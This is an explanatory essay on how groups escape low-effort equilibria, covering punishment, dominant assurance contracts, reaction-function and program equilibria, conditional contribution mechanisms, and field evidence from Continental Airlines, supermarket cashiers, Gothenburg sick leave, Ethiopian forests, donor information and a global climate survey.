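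Selfish players would not punish in the last round, when it can no longer change anyone's behaviour, and expecting this, they would not punish in earlier rounds either, but players in the experiments did punish. When punishment was possible and groups stayed together, contributions climbed towards the maximum, and by the final round more than four fifths of players gave everything. Without punishment, more than half gave nothing in the final round. Punishment raised contributions even when the experimenters reshuffled groups every round, which left punishers little to gain if the people they punished later gave more.

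Early on, punishment lowered average earnings because players spent so much on it. In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment raised earnings in the long games, where the threat was usually enough and players rarely had to carry it out. But in the same year, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported that in some of the 16 cities they studied, players often punished people who had given more than they themselves had given.

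Punishment has a smaller role in a weakest-link game. When the whole group is giving high effort, nobody gains by giving less alone, so fines matter only when players expect low effort from the others. If someone in the Texas game expects the minimum to be 1, each extra unit of effort loses 10 cents, so a fine of more than 10 cents for each unit below 7 would make full effort the best reply whatever the others did. Once everyone gives 7, nobody has to pay for fines, and the group can stay there without the threat of them.

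According to Dong and colleagues, Le Lec and colleagues found in 2014 that letting players fine one another after each round raised efficiency in the weakest-link game. In Dugar's 2010 study, messages of disapproval without fines also helped to some extent. A player who cares only about money would ignore disapproval in a public-good game, but in a weakest-link game could take it as a sign that others intend to work hard next time.

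### Which remedies also reduce free riding

In a weakest-link game, a remedy only has to make players sure that the others will put in high effort, but in a linear public-good game, giving loses a player money even when everyone else gives. An entry fee doesn't change that loss, because players have already paid it whatever they give afterwards. A group's record of high giving doesn't change it either. A bonus that raised m, a player's own return on each unit given, above 1 would make giving profitable, but only while the bonus lasted.

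Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Speakers promised to cooperate in 79% of cases, but only 12% of those who promised did so. Listeners cooperated after only 10% of the promises. Written promises therefore worked in the stag hunts but had almost no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking them was always more profitable.

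Yet Isaac and Walker (1988) found communication very effective in a public-good experiment, as Charness mentions. Its players could discuss the problem as a group, instead of reading a single line from a stranger. Discussion could also reassure conditional cooperators that others will give.

Shared identity can in principle work in both kinds of game, but it must be stronger to overcome free riding. If a player puts weight α on the average payoff of the others, giving to a public good is worthwhile only when α is above 1 − m, or 0.6 at m = 0.4. In Chen and Chen's pairs, a weight of one third was enough. Chen and Chen cite a public-good experiment by Eckel and Grossman (2005) in which team membership alone did not overcome self-interest, although solving problems together raised cooperation.

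Exclusion and punishment can work against free riders who care only about money, because they lower the payoff from free riding. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let members of public-good groups expel one another by majority vote, and contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had. But the threat has to stay in place. When Fehr and Gächter allowed punishment and then removed it, contributions fell again. By contrast, Brandts and Cooper's weakest-link groups largely kept up their effort after the bonus shrank.

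## Binding conditional promises: theory and tests

Someone who makes a binding promise of "I will if you will" never ends up working alone. If everyone in the group makes the same promise, nobody gains by holding back, because the others would then hold back too. Binding conditional promises can therefore address both doubt about whether others will work and free riding. The difficulty is deciding what happens when everyone's promise depends on everyone else's.

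### Refund guarantees

The most familiar version is the assurance contract. People pledge money or work towards a project and owe nothing if the pledges fall short of a target, as on many crowdfunding sites. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a river floods. The table shows one resident's payoffs.

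| | Others stay at home | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident stays at home** | 0 | 950 |
| **Resident helps, no guarantee** | −100 | 900 |
| **Resident helps, work starts only if enough people come** | 0 | 900 |

Without a guarantee, staying at home is better whatever the others do. The guarantee removes the risk of losing 100 but leaves the 50 that a resident gains by letting the others do the work. So the mayor also announces that the town will build the dike only if every resident agrees to help. Someone who stays at home then gets 0 whatever the others do, and everyone helping becomes an equilibrium, even if all the residents are selfish.

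Nobody agreeing is still an equilibrium, because one resident's agreement makes no difference when the others refuse. Tabarrok adds a small inconvenience to agreeing, such as the walk to the town hall, which leaves only two equilibria: either everyone agrees or nobody does. If the walk lowers a resident's payoff by 1, it is worth taking when the chance that all the others agree is above 1/900. This condition is easy to meet in a small town. But if a thousand residents are each 99% likely to agree, independently of one another, the chance that the other 999 all agree is about 1 in 23,000, and a resident who knows this stays at home.

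### A bonus if the project fails

Tabarrok calls his solution a dominant assurance contract. An entrepreneur sets a price, a target number of people and a bonus. If enough people accept, each pays the price and the entrepreneur provides the good. If too few accept, nobody pays, and the entrepreneur gives the bonus to everyone who accepted.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) uses the example of a good worth $100 to each person and priced at $80. Suppose there are ten people, the good is provided only if all ten accept, and anyone who accepts gets a $5 bonus if someone else refuses. If the other nine accept, the tenth gains $20 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If anyone else refuses, the tenth gains $5 by accepting and still nothing by refusing. Accepting is therefore better whatever a person expects the others to do. Since everyone accepts, the entrepreneur never has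 to pay the bonus.

The result is weaker if the target is only eight of the ten. It is still not an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, because a lone accepter would collect $5. But a person who expects eight others to accept does better by refusing and enjoying the good for free. If nobody randomises, exactly eight people accept in equilibrium, and the contract does not determine which eight.

In a similarly structured experiment covered in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a project could go ahead only if several owners sold their assets, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners sold.

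A badly priced contract can attract people who hope it will fail. If the entrepreneur asks $110 for a good worth $100 and needs all ten people to accept, there are equilibria in which nine accept to collect the bonus and the tenth refuses. The entrepreneur then pays $45 in bonuses and does not produce the good.

The entrepreneur must also know roughly what the good is worth to people. In Tabarrok's example, each person's value is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract for a large group requires about half of them to accept, and it fails about half the time. The entrepreneur's profit comes from the cases in which exactly the required number accept, because only then is each accepter indispensable, and those cases become rarer as the group grows. By Tabarrok's formula, expected profit is about 2 from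 a hundred people who value the good at about 50 in total, and about 20 from ten thousand people who value it at about 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, also expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses on groups of ten students at Purdue University. Each group had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project, and everyone could watch the pledges arrive. Each student saw only their own value for the project, a random number between 20 and 100, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. If the group missed the target, the students got their pledges back, plus a bonus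 of 20% of their pledges in some versions.

| | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Students who pledged nothing to a failed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund only** | 43.5% | 86 | 22% |
| **Refund and bonus** | 60.5% | 29 | 8% |
| **Refund, and bonus for pledges in the first minute** | 67.0% | 50 | 8% |

The two bonus versions did not differ significantly in how many projects succeeded, but the early bonus cost less because it covered fewer pledges. With a refund only, groups that started slowly usually failed. Cason and colleagues proved that early pledges should not affect the chance of success if players consider only the payoffs still to come. They therefore attribute the pattern to conditional cooperation, in which people take a slow start as a sign that others will not pledge.

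The bonus did not prevent every failure. When all pledges earned a bonus, 94% of projects came close enough to the target for one student to gain by paying the rest, compared with 65% without a bonus. At that point the students no longer doubted that the project was within reach, but each could wait for somebody else to finish it. Many waited until the last seconds, and some projects just missed the target.

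An earlier test, Cason and Zubrickas's *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), also found that people responded to bonuses as predicted, with the kind of deviations that the logit equilibrium describes. Refunds alone may matter less when contributions still do some good if the total misses the target. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), contributions earned a return even when the target was missed. Almost all groups reached the target, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Refunds that people could choose afterwards performed relatively poorly.

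### Rules that react to what others do

An assurance contract has one target. Gudmundsson and Hougaard instead let each player submit a reaction function, the kind of binding rule described in the first section. They have in mind smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that can hold people's deposits and pay them out under rules nobody can change later.

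An outcome can occur only if each player does what their own rule prescribes, given what the others do. Mathematicians call such an outcome a fixed point. If both rowers from the first section submit the rule "row if he rows, rest if he rests", then both rowing and both resting are fixed points. One man rowing alone is not, because it breaks both rules. If one man's rule is to match his partner and the other's is to do the opposite, there is no fixed point.

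Because a set of rules can allow several outcomes (fixed points) or none, Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges it by the fixed point they like best and prefers any fixed point to none. They also require one fixed point to be at least as good for every player as any other. A set of rules that meets this requirement is a reaction-function equilibrium if no player can reach a fixed point they like better by changing only their own rule.

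In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both players matching is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to always withholding gets 2 instead of 3. No other pair of rules makes joint effort an equilibrium outcome in this game.

The definition also permits some strange equilibria. With four or more players, every outcome, however bad, has rules that support it. With those rules in place, a change by one player leaves the group with no other fixed point, so a player who wants a better outcome can't reach one by deviating alone.

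Gudmundsson and Hougaard introduce safe play to exclude the worst of these. A rule is safe if, whatever the others do, a player who follows it gets at least as much as he could guarantee alone. Each rower can guarantee himself 2 by resting, so under a safe rule he never rows while his partner rests. Matching and always resting are both safe.

In their remark about a "race to the bottom", Gudmundsson and Hougaard note that if the outcome in which everyone takes a safe action is a Nash equilibrium, it is also a safe reaction-function equilibrium, because the players can submit rules that always prescribe those actions. But whenever a safe reaction-function equilibrium exists, there is also a safe one whose outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another.

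The proof adds one line to each player's rule. Each rower starts with "always rest" and adds "but row if he rows". The new line applies only when the partner is rowing, so neither man risks rowing alone, and the only new fixed point is the one in which both row. A man who then changes his own rule can reach only that outcome or outcomes he could reach before the lines were added. The proof needs a safe equilibrium to start from, and some games have none.

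### Matching the lowest effort

In a weakest-link game, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend the rule of matching the lowest effort among the others. The three people in the first section chose efforts of 7, 7 and 3 at an effort cost c of 0.5. In the ordinary game, the two who chose 7 lost 0.5 each and the third earned 1.5.

Now suppose each of them deposits the most they are willing to invest, and a contract applies the matching rule to the deposits. The contract invests 3 for each player, returns the remaining 4 to each of the two who deposited 7, and everyone earns 1.5. The player who deposited 3 would have earned 3.5 by depositing 7, without risk, because the contract returns any excess. As long as everyone uses the matching rule, depositing 7 is never worse than depositing less.

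This rule follows from two requirements. First, a player should do at least as well as they would by adopting the rule the others share, provided that the shared rule never answers more effort with less. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that a player must then match the others whenever the others all give the same effort. Second, a player should respond the same way to situations that give them the same payoffs. If the other two give 3 and 7, the player's payoffs are the same as if both gave 3. The reply to 3 and 3 must be 3, so the reply to 3 and 7 must also be 3.

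### Matching the average, rounded down

Matching the minimum is the best reply in a weakest-link game, but in a linear public-good game the best reply is always to give nothing. The same two requirements point to a different rule in the public-good game, because a player's payoff depends on the total that the others give. If the others give 4 and 8, the total is the same as for 6 and 6, so the rule's reply is 6. If they give 4 and 7, the total is the same as for 5 and 6, so the reply can be either 5 or 6. The rule is therefore to match the average, rounded up or down if it is not a whole number.

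An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose three people have 10 tokens each and m is 0.5. If everyone gives 10, each is 5 better off than if nobody gives. Now suppose two players match the others' average contribution while the third gives a fixed amount. The table shows the highest fixed point and the third player's gain compared with nobody giving.

| Third player always gives | The other two, rounding down | Third player's gain | The other two, rounding up | Third player's gain |
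|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 each | 5 | 10 each | 5 |
| 9 | 9 each | 4.5 | 10 each | 5.5 |
| 8 | 8 each | 4 | 9 each | 5 |
| 0 | 0 each | 0 | 1 each | 1 |

If the others round up, the third player gains by giving 9 instead of 10. Each of the others sees an average of 9.5 and still gives 10, so the third player saves a token at their expense. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to round up. If the others round down, they also give 9, and the third player loses 0.5 by giving less.

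Rounding up can also be unsafe. At m = 0.4, a player who answers gifts of 0 and 1 by giving 1 gets back 0.8, for a net loss of 0.2. Rounding down is safe for every m that makes the game a public-good game. It isn't always the most profitable rule, as Gudmundsson and Hougaard acknowledge, because a player whose partners give unconditionally would earn more by giving nothing.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated how such rules might evolve, using the game from Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. Each of 100 runs began with a pool of 500 rules that gave nothing. The simulation drew groups of four at random and repeatedly replaced the lowest-earning rules with slightly altered copies of the highest-earning ones. In the range where players ended up giving a lot, the surviving rules stayed close to the average rounded down. But the simulation always calculated payoffs at the highest fixed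 point, so it could not test whether real groups would reach that point.

### Zero effort is still a fixed point

Under either matching rule, zero effort by everyone is still a fixed point, because each player gives 0 when all their partners do. Every other common effort level is also a fixed point. The theory predicts the best one only because it assumes either that players judge a set of rules by the fixed point they prefer, or that the contract implements the highest one.

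A contract can find the highest fixed point of the players' rules by assuming that everyone gives the maximum, then applying the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. This always works if no rule lowers a player's effort when others give more. If the procedure started at zero, three players with matching rules would stay at zero.

This weakens the claim that conditional commitment by itself ends the race to the bottom, but it does not make the contract useless. In an ordinary weakest-link game, each player has to guess what the others will do and is worse off if the guess is wrong. Here the players can read the procedure in advance, and a player with a matching rule loses nothing if someone else deposits too little. Players still can't be sure that the others will take part. If signing up takes a little effort, like the walk to the town hall in Tabarrok's example, everyone staying away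 is a strict equilibrium.

Another approach is to choose rules that don't depend on each other in a circle. Suppose one player in a three-player weakest-link game always gives 7, another matches that player, and the last matches the lower of the two. The only fixed point is then 7 for everyone, much as in the lines of players in the Sydney experiment. But whoever commits to 7 unconditionally risks that the others have not submitted matching rules. One committed player isn't enough if the other two both match the minimum of everyone else, because both giving 0 is still consistent with their rules.

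A chain of conditional promises can't prevent free riding, because the last player in the chain can give nothing without changing what anyone else does. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, joint effort requires both players to match each other, but then joint withholding is always a fixed point too, so something besides the players' rules has to select joint effort.

Contracts of this kind also suit money better than labour. A program can hold a deposit and return part of it, but it cannot make a ground crew work faster. To use such a contract with ground crews, the airline would need a reliable measure of each crew's effort and a deposit large enough that losing it would matter.

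### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists had studied a related idea under the name program equilibrium. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, both could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise withholds effort. A player who submits a different program loses the other's cooperation. Because the program decides by comparing texts, two identical copies can only cooperate, which avoids the problem of several fixed points.

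Kalai and colleagues (2010) obtained a similar result with commitment devices that respond to one another. In both models, commitments between two players can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. This includes bad outcomes such as mutual withholding, because if one player submits a program that always withholds effort, the other can do no better than withhold too.

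Gudmundsson and Hougaard object that comparing program texts is fragile. Two cooperative programs withhold effort from each other if their wording differs at all, and a program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself withholds effort even from a program that always cooperates. A rule that reacts to actions doesn't depend on how the partner's rule is written.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) avoids the fragility by letting programs run one another. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small fixed probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates unconditionally and every program above it in the chain copies that. The small chance of unconditional cooperation selects the good outcome, as starting at the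 top does for a contract. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extended the method to larger groups and more outcomes. They found that such programs can match the full range of Tennenholtz's result only if they share a source of random numbers.

### Promises that bind only partly

Most people have no contract or program to enforce their promises, but they may dislike breaking them. Heller and Sturrock (2017), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, study two partners who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. A partner's payoff is

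(own effort) × (partner's effort) − (k/2) × (own effort)²,

where k, the cost of effort, lies between 1 and 2. The best reply is the partner's effort divided by k, which is always a little less than the partner gives. At k = 1.1, the best reply to full effort is about 0.91, the best reply to that is about 0.83, and so on down. Zero effort is the only equilibrium, although full effort by both would give each partner 0.45.

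Suppose both partners first announce an effort, and a partner who breaks the promise loses (r/2) × (gap between promise and effort)² in payoff, where r measures how much that partner minds breaking it. If r is very small, the promises have almost no effect and both partners end up at zero effort.

Surprisingly, they also end up at zero if r is very large. Both then do almost exactly what they promised, so choosing a promise amounts to choosing an effort level, and each wants to promise slightly less than the other.

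Promises work at intermediate values of r. For two partners with the same r and k = 1.1, the formulas imply that both promise full effort when r is between about 0.03 and 7.8. At r = 5, each delivers about 0.98 and earns about 0.43. Each promise is credible enough to influence the partner, who is still free enough to respond by working harder. Both partners promise full effort in this way only if k is below 1.25.

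A completely binding promise therefore doesn't help in this game if it is unconditional, because partners sustain effort by responding to each other's effort. A partially binding promise leaves them some freedom to respond. A promised reaction function can bind completely because the response is part of the commitment.

Heller and Sturrock also asked which attitude to promises would survive if the attitudes of more successful people spread. They found that a population whose members all have the same r is stable only if r is the highest level that still supports full promises. This result assumes that each partner knows how much the other minds breaking a promise, though they report that weaker versions hold when people only sometimes know this.

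### Visible plans and a veto

Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies a stag hunt without any commitment. Two players each prepare an action, get an imperfect look at what the other is preparing, and decide whether to act or start again. They act only if both agree to, and each restart delays the payoff and makes it worth slightly less. Either player can change plans after a restart, so neither is bound, but each can refuse to act.

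The veto alone does not remove the low-effort equilibrium. If both players always prepare the safe action and go ahead, neither gains by preparing anything else. But a player can gain if players occasionally make mistakes. In the rowing game, suppose joint rowing pays 3, joint resting pays 2 and resting beside a rowing partner pays 2.5. A man who normally rests mistakenly prepares to row, and goes through with it, in 1% of rounds. If his partner can see his preparations clearly, the partner can prepare to row every time and refuse to go ahead until the man also prepares to row.

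On average this takes a hundred rounds. If each delay lowers the payoff by 0.1%, waiting is worth about 2.7, more than the 2 from resting now. If each delay lowers it by 1%, waiting is worth only about 1.5. The break-even point is about 0.5% a round.

Kuhle proves that as the signals become accurate and the loss from delay becomes small, the probability of joint effort approaches 1 in every equilibrium, even when withholding is risk-dominant. Like Tabarrok's bonus, the mistakes give a player a reason to prepare for joint effort even when the other normally withholds it.

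The result depends on the veto. If either player can costlessly force both to act, someone who prepared to row can end up rowing alone, and the low-effort equilibrium returns. That equilibrium disappears if forcing costs more than the payoff from withholding while the partner works, but it can survive a small cost. The model covers only two players, and in a large group it could take a very long time for everyone to make the same mistake at once.

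### Tests of conditional contributions

Fischbacher and colleagues never played their contribution tables against one another, but economists at Heidelberg have tested mechanisms that do something similar. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes one in which each person either contributes or doesn't, and sends a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k people contribute in total".

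Suppose five people can each give one unit and m is 0.4. Each person gets back 0.4 for every unit given, so a contributor comes out ahead if at least three people give, including themselves. The message "if at least three" is therefore free of risk, while "if at least two" could mean giving 1 and getting back only 0.8. Reischmann and Oechssler call the risk-free messages unexploitable. They prove that if people send only these messages and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto-efficient. In their experiment, stable outcomes matched the prediction, and contributions were higher than when people chose how much to give without conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, had also found higher contributions with conditional messages.

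In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let people vary the amount as well. Each person sent two messages of the form "I will contribute x if the total is at least y". When everyone knew the others' payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto-efficient. With only one message each, people contributed less in early periods but about as much later on.

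These results are encouraging, but a Pareto-efficient outcome can still include free riders. In the example with five people, suppose three contribute and two refuse. The contributors gain 0.2 each and the other two gain 1.2 each. If all five contributed, each would gain 1, raising the group's total from 3 to 5 but leaving the two who refused worse off. The outcome with three contributors is therefore Pareto-efficient. An efficiency rate of 80% does not measure how many people contributed everything they could.

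International negotiators can also choose between separate promises and a common one. Suppose three countries can each contribute to a shared goal and m is 0.5. A country that pledges one more unit on its own gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so it pledges nothing. Now suppose each country proposes a level for all three, and the lowest proposal binds everyone. If the common level rises by one unit, each country gives up 1 and gets back 1.5, because the other two also contribute one more. Each country therefore does best by proposing the maximum. As with the deposits in the weakest-link game, a country that proposes more than the others loses nothing.

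A common commitment can fail when countries differ. If one country gets back only 0.3 per unit, raising the common level by one unit brings it 0.9 and costs it 1. It therefore proposes zero, which holds the others to zero too. Negotiators could try to prevent this by tailoring each country's commitment to its circumstances, but that gives the countries more to bargain over.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared individual pledges, common agreements tailored to each participant, and uniform common commitments in the laboratory. Participants had different costs and benefits and could stay out of the negotiations. Uniform commitments produced the most cooperation, whether the experimenters enforced agreements or left people free to break them. Enforcement increased cooperation most under the uniform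 commitment.

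## Field studies and surveys of conditional effort

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether an idle group is in a low-effort equilibrium. Researchers may see how hard people work, but they rarely know what each person would gain by working harder or what each expects of the others. Members of a group do tend to behave alike, but this may be because they influence one another, because they face the same conditions, or because similar people joined the same group. A race to the bottom requires mutual influence, but either of the other two causes can also leave a whole group idle.

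Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the difficulty of separating these causes the reflection problem. Suppose the ground crew at one airport gives an average effort of 3, and a better-equipped crew at another gives 6. Perhaps colleagues don't affect one another, and the equipment adds 3 units to everyone's effort. Or perhaps the equipment adds only 1.5, and each worker gives another half unit for every unit by which the crew's average rises. That also produces a gap of 3, because 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. Manski proves that when everyone in a group faces the same conditions, one cannot tell from data on their behaviour which explanation is right.

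A change that reaches only some members can show whether colleagues affect one another's effort. If the first airport gives the new equipment to half its crew and colleagues don't affect one another, that half gives 3 units more effort and the other half gives no more than before. If colleagues do affect one another as in the second account, the half with new equipment gives 2.25 units more and the other half gives 0.75 units more.

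But finding that workers influence each other's effort doesn't show that a group is in a low-effort equilibrium. As the theory section showed, a game with smooth payoffs has two symmetric equilibria only if, somewhere between them, each person's best response rises at least one for one with everyone else's effort. If workers cut their effort by half a unit for each unit that everyone else cut, a slump would spread through the crew but would not persist after its cause was gone.

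### An airline's bonus

In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a punctuality target. This gave each employee an incentive to free ride. Suppose the bonus is $100 and a baggage handler who hurries all month raises the chance of meeting the target by one in ten thousand. Hurrying then raises the handler's expected bonus by one cent.

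Performance nevertheless rose, according to *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001). In the 2000 version, Knez and Simester compare changes at airports where workers could earn the bonus with changes at airports where they couldn't. They think the scheme worked because Continental had organised its employees into autonomous work groups, whose members could monitor one another.

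This case combines two kinds of game. At the gate, one slow team delays the plane, as in a weakest-link game. Across the airline, one plane hardly affects the bonus, so the game among the 35,000 workers is closer to a public-good game with a threshold. A selfish worker therefore won't hurry just because he is sure that everyone else at the gate will. Somebody has to put pressure on slow colleagues, which is tiresome and benefits everyone else. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were in much the same position when they paid to punish free riders.

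The comparison between airports controls for anything that affected the whole airline at once, but not for other reforms that reached only the airports with the bonus, and Continental did not choose those airports at random. The comparison also doesn't show that the crews had been stuck in a low-effort equilibrium. A better test of that would be to withdraw the bonus and see whether punctuality lasted, as effort largely did when Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus in their laboratory experiment.

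### Fast and slow cashiers

A slow supermarket cashier leaves the others more customers to serve but doesn't stop them from working. Checkout work is therefore closer to a public-good game than to a weakest-link game, and a selfish cashier might slow down when a fast colleague arrives to share the load. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) contrast this prediction with the opposite one, that social pressure or learning would make cashiers speed up.

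Mas and Moretti used scanner data from a large grocery chain to measure each cashier's speed from moment to moment. They report that the timing of staff changes during the day was unsystematic. If managers had sent their fastest cashiers to the tills whenever everyone was busy, they could have mistaken the effect of busy periods for cashiers' influence on one another. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009), the study covered 394 cashiers in six stores, and the arrival of one very fast worker raised the whole group's speed by 1%.

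Mas and Moretti found that cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see a fast colleague who couldn't see them. The cashiers also responded more to people with whom they often shared a shift.

The cashiers responded to the colleagues who could see them. This does not fit well with the simplest form of conditional cooperation, in which someone who wants to match her colleagues should respond to the ones she can see. The cashiers' behaviour is closer to what players do under a threat of punishment, even though the punishment was probably no worse than a disapproving look. The study also covers only small changes among people who were already working, so it cannot show whether effort would collapse without the fast cashiers.

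### Sick leave in Gothenburg

In 1988 the Swedish city of Gothenburg ran an experiment much like the half-crew test. Swedish sickness insurance paid most workers 90% of their usual earnings and required a doctor's certificate from the eighth day of an absence. From July to December, the insurance office let residents born on even dates wait until the fifteenth day. People born on odd dates kept the old rule, as did commuters who lived outside the city.

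Hesselius, Johansson and Nilsson (2009), in *Sick of your colleagues' absence?*, studied about 3,000 workplaces with 10 to 100 employees. On average, the looser rule covered about 35% of a workplace's employees, but the share varied widely. In the first half of the year, employees had taken an average of 2.32 days off in absences shorter than 15 days. The looser rule raised this by about 0.89 days for the workers it covered.

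It also affected their colleagues. If all of a worker's colleagues had the looser rule rather than none, the worker's own absence would rise by 0.55 days. The effect was largest in workplaces of 10 to 20 people and shrank as workplaces grew. In the same comparison for 1987, before the experiment, neither a worker's own birth date nor colleagues' birth dates had a significant effect.

Hesselius and colleagues considered three reasons for the spread. Workers may like being off at the same time, they may learn from one another how the insurance works, or they may resent covering for absent colleagues and take time off in return. The first two should affect workers under either rule, while resentment should mainly affect those still under the old rule. The table shows how many more days a worker would be absent if all colleagues, rather than none, had the looser rule, with standard errors in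 brackets.

| | Absences under 8 days | Absences under 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers under the looser rule** | −0.02 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.46) |
| **Workers under the old rule** | 0.37 (0.14) | 0.60 (0.22) |

Only workers under the old rule showed a statistically significant response, which Hesselius and colleagues take as a sign of reciprocity or concern for fairness. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence that absence spreads, because the estimates for workers under the looser rule are too imprecise to differ reliably from those for workers under the old rule. For absences under 15 days, the two estimates differ by 0.33 days, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the estimates are independent.

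If all of a worker's colleagues come under the looser rule, their absence rises by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 days, and the worker, still under the old rule, takes about 0.6 days more. The worker therefore takes between a half and two thirds of a day more for each extra day the colleagues take, so each round of imitation is smaller than the one before. The contribution tables from Zurich also show this kind of imperfect matching.

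A Norwegian study by Anna Aasen Godøy and Harald Dale-Olsen points to a similar figure. It used the fact that some family doctors grant sick leave more readily than others. Science Norway's *Your sick leave infects your colleagues, too* reports that when a lenient doctor led one person to take five extra days, each of the three closest colleagues took about two more. The three colleagues also influence one another, so their combined six extra days don't imply that absence would keep spreading without end. If four people all affect each other equally, these figures imply that a worker takes about 0.22 extra days for each extra day taken by any one colleague, and about 0.67 if all three take a day.

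A response below 1 means that imitation adds to the absence caused by a lax rule but, at least on average, does not trap a workplace in high absence. The Gothenburg data do not allow a direct test for a trap, because they end in December 1988 and the old rule returned the next month. Most absence is closer to a public-good problem, since the absent worker rests while others cover. Hesselius and colleagues note that just-in-time production is different, because one missing worker can stop the output of the whole line.

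### Forests in Ethiopia

Villagers who share a forest all gain if the young trees survive, but each family gains by letting its own cattle graze there. This is a public-good problem, because a family has a reason to overgraze even if it trusts the others not to. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, used an experiment to measure how many members of 49 forest user groups were conditional cooperators. They also surveyed how much effort members spent on monitoring, and compared both measures with the state of the forests.

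Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Conditional cooperators enforced cooperation mainly by spending time monitoring others. This is consistent with public-good experiments, in which a few free riders can cause conditional cooperators to contribute less unless someone can punish the free riders.

The researchers could not assign conditional cooperators to groups at random. A well-kept forest might be a cause of conditional cooperation rather than a result, since people who see one may learn to trust their neighbours. Fertile land or an able leader might also encourage both conditional cooperation and good forest care.

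Rustagi later found that young broadleaf trees did better where there were both formal rules and civic-minded users, but conifers, which cattle avoid, did not. Among the broadleaf trees, the effect was largest for the species that cattle damage most. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped the conifers too, so restrained grazing is the likelier explanation. Rustagi concludes that rules alone are not enough, but that when civic-minded members enforce them, free riding falls and others expect their neighbours to contribute more.

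### Telling donors what others gave

Charities can change expectations more directly by telling people what other donors have done. In 2004 Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reported an experiment at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to pay into two social funds. Students who read that 64% of others had given were slightly more likely to give than students who read that 46% had. In 2009 Jen Shang and Rachel Croson reported a similar experiment with callers to an American public radio station. In the most effective version, mentioning another member's large gift raised new members' gifts by 12%, or about $13, but the method had no significant effect on renewing members.

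Both are public-good problems, since anyone can listen to the radio station free. Because the information was assigned at random, the change can be attributed to it rather than to shared conditions or similarities between people. The change is in the same direction as conditional cooperation in the laboratory. But a new member may not know what a normal gift is, and may treat another person's donation as a hint about the right amount rather than as assurance that others are doing their share. That would explain why people who had given before responded less.

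### Pessimism about other people

The largest survey comparing people's willingness to act with what they expect of others was about climate change. It was part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 and had nearly 130,000 respondents in 125 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. In every country, the average guess was lower than the share of people who said they would give.

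Respondents with more optimistic guesses were also more willing to give, and each extra percentage point in the guess went with a 0.46-point higher chance of giving. Fischbacher and Gächter's average contribution table has a similar slope, although it measures tokens given and not the chance of saying yes. The survey can't show whether the guesses affect willingness to give or the reverse, since people may assume that others are as willing or unwilling to give as they are.

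Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the group thinks, and it can hold effort down in a stag hunt. Imagine a hundred people playing the rowers' game from the first section in random pairs. Sixty-nine would row if they thought that more than two thirds of the others were ready to, and the other 31 never row. Everyone guesses that only 43 are ready, so nobody rows, and seeing a hundred idle people seems to confirm the guess. If a trusted person then announced the true number, all 69 would row. If the true number were 60, the announcement would change nothing, because resting would still be the best reply.

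A household bears the whole cost of its 1% and receives a tiny share of the benefit, however many others give, so climate action by households is not a stag hunt. Learning that more people are willing to give can therefore sway only those who care about matching others. If the slope of 0.46 were entirely due to people responding to their beliefs about others, correcting the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points.

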